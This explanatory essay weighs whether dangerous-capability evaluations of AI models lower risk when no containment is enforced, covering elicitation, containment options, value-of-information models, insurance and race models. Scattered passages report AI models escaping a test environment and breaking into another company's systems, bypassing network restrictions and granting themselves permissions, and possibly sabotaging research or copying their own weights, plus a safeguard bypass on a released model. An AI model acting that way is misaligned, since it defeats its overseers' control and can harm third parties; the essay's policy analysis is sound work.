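# Whether detecting dangerous AI capabilities without enforced containment reduces risk

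## What does it mean to detect a dangerous AI capability without containing it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. These harms are mostly large in scale: biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act on their own in ways their operators cannot stop. Developers test their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and some independent groups also test them. A finding is a test result that shows a model has such a capability or leaves the developer unable to rule it out.

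Detecting a dangerous capability provides information about a model but does not stop anyone from using it. That requires containment, which includes any restriction on the harm a capable model can do, from halting training to filtering users' requests. In many cases, nobody has a duty to impose such a restriction after a finding, and the developer alone decides whether to impose one.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its present form. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness already existed, and the paper called for tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths. It distinguished what a model can do from whether it tends to use those abilities to cause harm (its alignment). It also listed nine dangerous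 capabilities to look for, among them cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability to escape and spread beyond its developer's control. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

In Shevlane and colleagues' blueprint, test results go into a risk assessment, which would "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, deployment and security. Unless the assessment is binding, the developer is free to carry on. Shevlane and colleagues evidently wanted some binding requirements, since they asked policymakers to mandate external audits and to make clear in regulation that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. Testing has spread faster than such requirements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 12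 companies published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025 (statements of which capabilities would call for a response, and what the response would be), yet most risk management was still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

### How an evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the process into four steps. Testers work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks and, if it can, trigger an action such as withholding release.

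Suppose testers are worried that a model could help a person with no laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. They first ask experts in the field what that person would have to do and where most attempts would fail. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls these sticking points bottlenecks. Two possible bottlenecks are skill at the laboratory bench and writing a protocol (the full list of laboratory instructions) that would work.

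Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they need a safe proxy. The easiest to run is a set of exam questions, which also lets them compare the new model with an older one that they already consider safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, they may stop there. Testing a single bottleneck takes more work. The most demanding kind of test simulates a long stretch of the attack, with novices attempting a harmless version of the steps, some with the model and some without it. The model's uplift is how much better the novices with the model perform than those without it. As Barnett and Thiergart state explicitly, a poor result on a proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task.

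Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses may appear to lack knowledge that it has. Testers therefore rephrase prompts, give the model tools, retrain it on related material, or use a version without refusal training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" for this purpose. The assessment gives the policy only half marks for elicitation because the developer does not show that its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

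Last, the testers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, that calls for a response. A typical threshold in developers' policies is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create and deploy a biological weapon. No test score translates directly into that sentence. Someone has to judge whether, say, a large gain in protocol writing amounts to "significant help", which is one reason why developers so often report that they cannot rule a capability out. (How often the tests get it wrong is a separate matter.)

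Measuring a model and restricting it are different acts, often done by different people with different interests, and a model can be measured without ever being restricted. Barnett and Thiergart count the response to an evaluation as part of the evaluation, which fairly describes what developers say they intend.

### Capability is not risk

A capability is something a model can do, while risk depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be, so capability can be a poor guide to risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares two results from the virus example. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did laboratory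 work, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step task.

The first figure compares odds rather than probabilities. If one person in ten could write a feasible protocol unaided, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about one in three could with the model. That is still a large gain, but it is only in writing protocols, and the second result suggests that laboratory work remained a bottleneck for novices. Trained staff in a well-equipped laboratory don't have that bottleneck, so the same capability could matter more for them. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old, so it provides little evidence of how much current models would help a novice.

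The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, takes the same position. It says that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences as well as on the model. It focuses on marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what existing tools already allow. The draft notes that controls on physical materials may affect real-world risk more than any feature of the model.

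A rough way to put this together is to write expected harm as

number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × damage per success.

In a hypothetical case, a hundred people would try to cause harm, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 0.5% with it. The model therefore raises expected successes from 0.1 to 0.5. If a restriction keeps the model from 90 of them, the figure falls to 0.14 (ten people at 0.5% and ninety at 0.1%). Detecting the capability without restricting access leaves the figure at 0.5, unless the knowledge leads somebody to act differently, such as by strengthening a defence or making an attempt they would not otherwise have made.

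### The range of containment

Containment comes in degrees, and each form leaves something exposed.

| Form of containment | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Halted training | Stops the model from gaining further capability | The partly trained model, which staff can still use and thieves can still steal |
| Secured weights | Protects the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, from theft | Misuse by anyone with legitimate access |
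| Withheld release | Keeps the public from using the model | Use inside the company, and theft |
| Limited access | Admits only users whom the developer or a government has approved | Misuse or leaks by those users |
| Safeguards | Refuse or filter harmful requests and check accounts | Users who find a way round them |
| None | Nothing | All of the above |

A developer need not try these responses in order, and most developers combine several. Anthropic's recent models illustrate two of them. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company at first limited access to its Mythos model to a group of key partners because of the model's skill at exploiting software flaws. It then released Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards for public use. Shevlane and colleagues also mention milder responses, such as training a smaller model than planned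 or changing the training data. The response in the last row of the table is permanent for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Why release is too late a point to start

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still only on a company's servers. Much of the discussion assumes instead that the danger begins when the public gets access. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models, so it has some standing to criticise a system built around tests before release. The paper contrasts models with cars, for which crash tests work because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them, and a car that stays in the factory hurts nobody. Thieves may steal an unreleased model, to use it or learn from it. Employees may misuse it, and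 few people outside would know. The model itself, running as an agent inside the company, may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere.

A developer can withdraw a public release or stop internal use of a model. Training is much harder to undo, because once the weights exist they can be stolen, even if nobody ever runs the model again. When security is weak, withholding release after finding a dangerous capability therefore contains the risk less than it appears to.

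METR considers tests before release probably necessary, but it also wants earlier tests, at least before widespread internal use. It also calls for forecasts of the next model's capabilities, better security for weights, monitoring of internal use, and disclosure of how the company makes decisions. To prevent a dangerous model from being created, testers must look for precursor capabilities in weaker models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursor appears well before the dangerous capability, and nobody can yet show that it will.

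When METR published the argument, it rested mostly on reasoning about what might happen, but there is now an actual case. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Who can lift the restriction

A developer chooses a voluntary restriction and can withdraw it for any reason. Enforced containment is a restriction that someone else can compel the developer to apply, with a penalty for failing to do so. The two can look identical from outside, and the difference shows mainly under pressure, such as when a competitor releases a similar model or the restriction starts to cost a lot of money.

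Anthropic's models have been under both voluntary and government-imposed limits within a single month. The company chose the limits on Mythos and the safeguards on Fable 5, but on 12 June 2026 the US government imposed its own restrictions. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department sent a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees and that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The department eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fortune (2026) confirms that Fable 5 then became available again worldwide.

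This was enforced containment, but a capability test did not trigger it. The capability was already known by the time the government acted. According to Gold, it did so after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

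Some cases fall in between. In the same weeks, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. This was not an order, but OpenAI had just watched a rival lose access to its own products and may not have felt free to decline.

### Four cases to compare

Whether detection without enforced containment reduces risk is a question about differences, so it needs a baseline. There are four cases:

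- no test;
- a test with no restriction after a finding;
- a test with voluntary restriction;
- a test with enforced containment.

A developer may restrict a model without testing it, for example by filtering questions about viruses without measuring how well the model can answer them. A test should therefore be credited only with the precautions that the developer would not have taken without it.

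Write H for expected harm in each case. The effect of testing where restriction is voluntary then splits into two parts:

H(voluntary) − H(no test) = [H(test alone) − H(no test)] + [H(voluntary) − H(test alone)].

The first bracket is the effect of the information itself, which could raise or lower risk. The second is the effect of what the developer then does, and it is zero if the developer does nothing. A sceptic and a supporter of testing may disagree about only one of the two.

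Some of these comparisons have better evidence than others. No one has directly measured the first one in AI. The leading developers test their leading models, so untested models differ in too many other ways to serve as a control group, and catastrophic harms are too rare to give useful counts. The nearest data come from infectious disease, where researchers have followed people who took a test and faced little pressure to isolate. It is debatable how far those findings apply to AI.

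For the second bracket, the record of what developers did after a finding shows whether restrictions followed and how long they lasted, but any effect on harm has to be inferred. Voluntary and enforced restriction can be compared for the same models in June 2026, but only over 18 days and with no measure of harm under either. The only basis for comparing enforced containment with no testing at all is theory and the experience of other industries. Controlled trials in this field, including the laboratory study, compared people with and without a model. Nobody has run a trial that assigned some models to be tested and others to go untested.

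## How can a finding lower risk when nobody is obliged to act on it?

Without compulsion, a finding lowers risk only if somebody, inside or outside the company, chooses to act on it. The standard measure of what a test contributes to a decision is the value of information: the expected payoff from choosing after the result, minus the best expected payoff from choosing without it. In symbols,

value of information = E[max E(payoff | result)] − max E(payoff),

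where "max" means picking the best available option. In the first term the decision-maker sees the result and then picks. In the second she picks one option and lives with it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses value of information to compare possible health studies, and describes the gain as a smaller chance of making the wrong decision. The value is zero if every result would lead to the same choice, however accurate the test is.

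Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply this to companies that evaluate their own AI agents and repair the faults they find. If the company can't make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation gains it nothing and it loses the cost of evaluating. Less obviously, the value is also zero if repairs are free and the company can fix everything, because it would then fix everything anyway. The same goes for dangerous capabilities. A developer that would put its strictest safeguards on every model gets as little from a test as one that would never restrict anything. (These are results from a model. Zhang and Esposito's data, from an AI job interviewer, can't show whether evaluation caused the improvement they observed.)

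### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. Open release brings a benefit of 30 and, if the model is dangerous, a harm of 100. Restricted release brings a benefit of 5 and no harm.

| Choice | Payoff if safe (0.8) | Payoff if dangerous (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 30 | −70 | 10 |
| Restricted release | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without a test, open release has the higher expected payoff, at 10. With a perfect test, the developer releases the model openly if it is safe and restricts it if it is dangerous, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25. The test therefore raises the expected payoff by 15 and reduces expected harm from 20 to zero. A test that misses one dangerous model in five but never flags a safe one raises the expected payoff by 12.

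These figures are also the most anyone should pay for each test, though real evaluations are harder to price. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that when two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary, but concedes that no single metric captures how informative an evaluation is.

Free information can't have negative value for a lone decision-maker, since she can always ignore it. That guarantee no longer holds once rivals also see the information and react to it.

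### Why the developer may put no value on the same test

Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, instead of all of it as before. Releasing a dangerous model openly now brings it 30 − 10 = 20, against 5 for restricting it, so it will release the model openly whatever the test result. Although the test is as accurate as before, it is worth nothing to the developer, and expected harm stays at 0.2 × 100 = 20.

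The other nine-tenths of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the developer. The one-tenth share is arbitrary, and with these payoffs the developer would start to restrict dangerous models once it bore more than a quarter of the harm. Even then it would undervalue the test. If it bore half the harm, testing would be worth 15 to society but only 5 to the developer, so the developer would pay for less testing than the public should want. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes investment in such tests as very small compared with the budgets for building more capable models. This is what one would expect if developers undervalue testing, though it could have other causes.

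Users share in the benefits of a release, so the developer doesn't capture all of the 30 either. If it kept only a third of the benefits and bore a tenth of the harm, openly releasing a dangerous model would give it no net benefit (10 − 10), and it would prefer to restrict the model. Its choice therefore depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the benefit.

A developer would probably bear only a small share of a very large harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a major AI disaster could harm much of society beyond the company and its customers, and that the losses could be too large for the company or its insurer to cover. Some harms would also fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. The paper therefore predicts that AI companies will under-invest in prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that incentives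 to prevent harm weaken when harms are delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

### The product rule

When restriction is voluntary, a simple rule gives a rough estimate of how much harm testing averts:

share of harm averted = probability of detection × probability that a finding leads to restriction × share of harm the restriction prevents.

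Suppose that testers detect a dangerous capability 80% of the time, that half of findings lead to restriction, and that restriction prevents 70% of the harm. Testing would then avert 28% of the expected harm (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28), reducing it from 20 to 14.4 in the worked example.

None of these figures is a measurement, but the rule shows where improvement would matter most. Perfect detection would raise the share averted from 0.28 to 0.35, while certain restriction would double it to 0.56. Better tests do little good if developers often ignore the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an accurate finding may not lead to restriction: people may misunderstand its significance, or they may understand it but let other priorities override it. Clearer reporting might reduce misunderstanding but would do little about the second problem.

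The rule assumes that a developer's willingness to restrict a model is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. If the most dangerous models are also the most profitable, developers will be least willing to restrict them, and an average of 0.5 will be too optimistic. The rule also counts precautions the developer would have taken anyway as benefits of the test. It ignores harm done before the test, such as the theft of a half-trained model, and false alarms, each of which would lose a benefit of 25 in the worked example. Finally, it includes only what the developer does to its own model, but other people may also respond to a finding, and their responses could lower or raise the risk.

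### Who can act without compulsion

In the example, a developer that openly releases a dangerous model gains 20 and bears a tenth of the harm, which is 5, so it is better off by 15. If nobody can compel it to hold back, the finding lowers risk only if other pressures outweigh that 15 or people outside the company reduce the harm themselves. In both cases, somebody has to learn of the finding.

| Channel | Who must learn of the finding | What they can do |
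|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interest | Executives and directors who decide on release; staff; investors | Restrict the model, pay for safeguards, object, resign, sell shares |
| Defenders | Software maintainers, suppliers of synthetic DNA, health agencies | Fix flaws, screen orders, prepare treatments |
| Customers | Companies that build products on the model | Switch supplier, demand safeguards, add their own |
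| Insurers | Underwriters | Charge more, require precautions, refuse cover |
| Public pressure | Voters, journalists and lawmakers | Criticise the developer, pass rules for later models |

The developer's own interest can prompt the fastest response to a finding, because its staff see the result first. The main weakness of this incentive is that liability can't take more than the company's assets. A company whose assets are too small to cover the damages it might owe is "judgment-proof", and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) counts this among the distortions that lead companies to take too little care. Others bear any loss beyond what the company can pay, so liability deters least where the harm would be greatest. Concern for reputation is weakened because an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, would damage every developer's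 reputation. Each developer would therefore like the others to be careful, but it pays for all of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit.

Findings so far don't seem to have deterred investors, at least. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic disclosed in its share-offering documents that models had bypassed network restrictions and given themselves unauthorized permissions. The offering reportedly drew orders for about six times the available shares.

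Defenders are the only group in the table that can reduce harm even if the developer does nothing. If a warning let them halve the damage from a dangerous model, expected harm in the example would fall from 20 to 10 without any restriction on the model. To do this, they need some detail, such as what kind of software flaw the model can exploit, early enough to act on it.

Customers can affect what a developer earns. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each company over fees. The companies then add their own safety training and compete for consumers. In the basic model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents, but it has a reason to invest because companies that expect fewer accidents will pay more for access. It doesn't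 collect the full gain, so it may invest too little.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and I think this matters a lot here. A travel agency has good reason to avoid a chatbot that gives its customers bad legal advice, but it loses no bookings if a stranger uses the same AI model to design a virus. Trout uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that markets do much more to discourage accidents that hurt a company's customers than accidents that hurt third parties.

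### How much insurers can do

Insurers look like a better substitute for a regulator, since they can make cover conditional on precautions and raise the premium when a test goes badly. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how often the system makes errors, which amounts to an audit. It also reports a suggestion from the venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, that if a company has recorded a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover its directors and officers against personal liability. Executives might take that risk more seriously than a cost to the company.

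The available cover is small, though. The same story says that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a warning in Anthropic's offering documents that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Many insurers are also moving to exclude AI risks. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general liability policies across 49 US states.

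Insurers' capacity may grow, but some obstacles to coverage depend on the kind of harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six conditions for a risk to be insurable, including that losses are independent of one another and that nobody causes them on purpose. An attack that spreads through widely used software breaks the first of these conditions, and a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon breaks the second. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could expand to cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger ones are all but uninsurable. It also predicts that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse.

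Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophic risks, but only with government help. He proposes a mandate that would push the major developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and he doubts that such an insurer would emerge by itself. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.) Because his proposal would make insurance compulsory, it does little to show that voluntary insurance is enough.

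### What outsiders would need to see

Most of these channels depend on the developer telling someone what it found, and what it tells them also matters. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, argue that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm people could do if they stole the model or found a way round its refusals, while tests with safeguards estimate the harm they could do through the ordinary product.

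Testing only whether a model has a dangerous capability, or only whether it refuses dangerous requests, can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look harmless, but if it has the capability, the developer has to guard its weights against theft and should not release them. A model that readily complies may do little damage today because it doesn't know enough, but the same safeguards could fail on a more capable successor. If a model has the capability and complies, Bowen and colleagues want stronger safeguards before any release. Only a model that lacks the capability and refuses reliably looks safe enough for open release, and even then testers may have missed something.

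Bowen and colleagues tried this on four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, then tested refusals with 39 dangerous requests that were more realistic. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the capability scores would have treated the two models alike.

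This shows how the two results fit together, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. Thirty-nine requests is a small sample, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes the cut-offs (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) as arbitrary. If the accuracy cut-off were 80%, none of the four models would count as having the dangerous capability.

Bowen and colleagues argue that test results do more than show whether the current model is safe, because they also help people plan for the next model and for the failure of safeguards. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, and so needn't test whether a model refuses to do something dangerous if it can't do it anyway. I find the reply persuasive, especially where restriction is voluntary. A developer can then loosen its safeguards whenever it likes,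 and outsiders who have already seen the capability result will know which dangerous capabilities the change makes available.

Another objection is that making a version of a model without safeguards gives thieves something worth stealing. According to the paper, tight access controls can deal with this. To limit what the reports reveal, the proposal would let developers tell the public only whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to a government body in confidence. Defenders outside government might then learn too little to act on, unless that body passed the details along.

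### Findings as grounds for later rules

A finding that comes too late to change the release of one model may still affect the rules for the next. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes how developers can prepare for this by making if-then commitments. A developer commits to having protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. In his main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Y combines safeguards that a determined user can't get round with security that keeps terrorists from getting the weights.

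People who disagree about how soon such capabilities will arrive can still agree to this commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the commitment to bring in protections soon, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment also gives the company a reason to prepare. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's account of having to increase hiring in several teams to have its protections ready in time.

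In terms of the product rule, a commitment of this kind is meant to raise the probability that a finding leads to restriction. It works only if the developer would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain by releasing the model, which is 15 in the example. Karnofsky argues that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that more developers will be able to build dangerous models as costs fall. He also suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a less careful rival were close to overtaking it. Such a clause is reasonable for the developer, but it removes the restriction when competition makes the restriction most valuable.

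Karnofsky thinks the larger purpose of voluntary commitments is to try out rules that governments can later enforce. In September 2024 he thought practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and then regulation, in as little as about two years. The newsletter Transformer notes that this approach resembles a proposal by a group of prominent researchers for a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses in advance. A finding would then settle a question lawmakers had already framed, so they wouldn't have to start the argument from scratch.

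Making rules wait for findings can be dangerous. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can give early warning and inform policy, but argue that they should not be the main basis for it. A test can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one, so a finding marks the latest point at which to act. Karnofsky's partial answer is to leave a buffer by making protections due when a model nears the threshold.

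Governments and companies may also fail to act when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a commitment people might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met its conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody had signed such a commitment, and the conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, so this is weak evidence that a real one would fail. But it illustrates why Karnofsky wants the response agreed in advance. By the time a capability arrives, people may have grown used to weaker versions of it and no longer find it alarming.

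## How can a finding raise risk when no restriction follows?

Free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker, who can ignore it, but it can hurt a group, because no member can make the others ignore it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that information can enrich one person but be worthless or even harmful to the community as a whole.

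In his example, identical people trade claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units if the year is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell her claims to bad-year corn, which she knows are worthless, and buy more good-year corn. She ends up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone gets the news at once, prices change before anyone can profit, and each person still has 200, so the community would waste its money by paying for the news.

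Public news can do harm when people face different risks. Suppose two farmers live on opposite banks of a river that will flood one side. While neither knows which side, both gain from agreeing to share the surviving crop. If somebody tells them which side will flood before they agree, the farmer on the dry side has no reason to share and the other is ruined. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they finished trading. News is worth more when people can change what they produce, for example by planting only on the dry bank, and that gain has to be weighed against the harm.

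Hirshleifer's result shows that public information can hurt a group, but the harm comes from destroying insurance, which AI findings would not do. The case against publishing an AI finding depends instead on how people would react. Rivals might speed up, malicious users might learn which model to seek, a clean result might lead people to relax, and repeated findings without action might make inaction normal.

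### Rivals may speed up

Suppose a company announces that its model can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. Competitors learn that this is possible and that they are behind. One of them cuts its planned safety work from six months to three. The first company expects this and hurries too. An escape clause of the kind Karnofsky suggested would let both companies hurry without breaking their own policies.

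*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

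Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both plan complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 0.05. But it also adds a 0.1 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.05. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety.

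A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about other teams' capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk. In the same example, a team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety.

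Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Top of capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams don't know any capabilities. Compared with private knowledge, public knowledge raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less relative to corner-cutting. As µ rises, the risk falls faster when capabilities are private, because a disaster then requires a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every team is. When capabilities are public, a disaster only requires the top two teams to be close in capability.

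The last three columns correspond only loosely to no testing, private testing and published testing. "Capability" here means skill at building the AI first, which a dangerous-capability evaluation measures only indirectly. In the model, teams also know from the start exactly how much risk each cut in safety brings. Real developers don't, and finding out is the main purpose of testing. A developer that discovers its AI is more dangerous than it thought may cut safety less, but the model can't represent that response.

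### When luck matters, the result can reverse

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which better performance only improves the odds of winning. The larger the parameter m, which they call decisiveness, the more a lead improves those odds. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

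With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer below that. The danger of public knowledge comes from close races, where luck most quickly weakens the incentive to cut corners. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble, but under secrecy it might gamble in the hope that its rival is weak too. The size of the difference also varies. With the same enmity and capabilities but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

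In both models, however much luck matters, a race in which states know only their own capability is never safer than one in which they know nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so in practice the choice is usually between secrecy and disclosure. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, but say it is hard to quantify. Without a value for decisiveness in AI, the models can't show whether publishing a finding would raise or lower risk.

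Historical cases illustrate the argument. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American programme, and the United States had a satellite in orbit about four months later. The worry is that a close rival's public demonstration of an AI capability would prompt a similar rush. Uncertainty about a rival's progress has also driven races. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

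Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this example is less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so something other than fear of lagging must have kept the programme going. The cases are also chosen to match the theory, and none involves AI. The claim that safety findings make AI developers race harder therefore rests on models and analogies.

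Findings may also matter little here because, if no restriction follows, the developer releases the model and competitors can try it for themselves. They would learn more from using it than from a sentence in a safety report. A finding is most likely to set off a race when it concerns a model that rivals can't yet use, such as one still in training. Even then, not every rival would respond. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of another race model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

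Rivals may also be able to make a deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep to it out of self-interest, so it needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

### Malicious users may learn which model to seek

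Someone who wants to cause harm has many models to choose from and may be a poor judge of them. A novice can't easily tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus are correct, and each attempt to check them risks attracting attention. When testers publish a finding, they give him a comparison of the models graded by experts.

In the earlier example, the model raised each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If only ten of the hundred people happen to choose the model, the expected number of successes is 0.14. If news of the finding leads 50 of them to choose it, the expected number rises to 0.30, even though the model is no more dangerous than before. These numbers are invented, and the argument is based on reasoning about what attackers would do, not on a record of what they have done.

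A published finding can help attackers choose a model, especially when the model has an unexpected talent. It helps them less when the model is already the general-purpose leader, because developers advertise their best models' scores in biology and programming, and an attacker who picked the most capable model on the market would often be right. The risk also depends on whether attackers can get the model. They could learn from Anthropic's description of Mythos that it was skilled at exploiting software flaws, but the company had limited access to a group of partners. When a developer publishes such a finding without restricting access, attackers can open an account and use the model.

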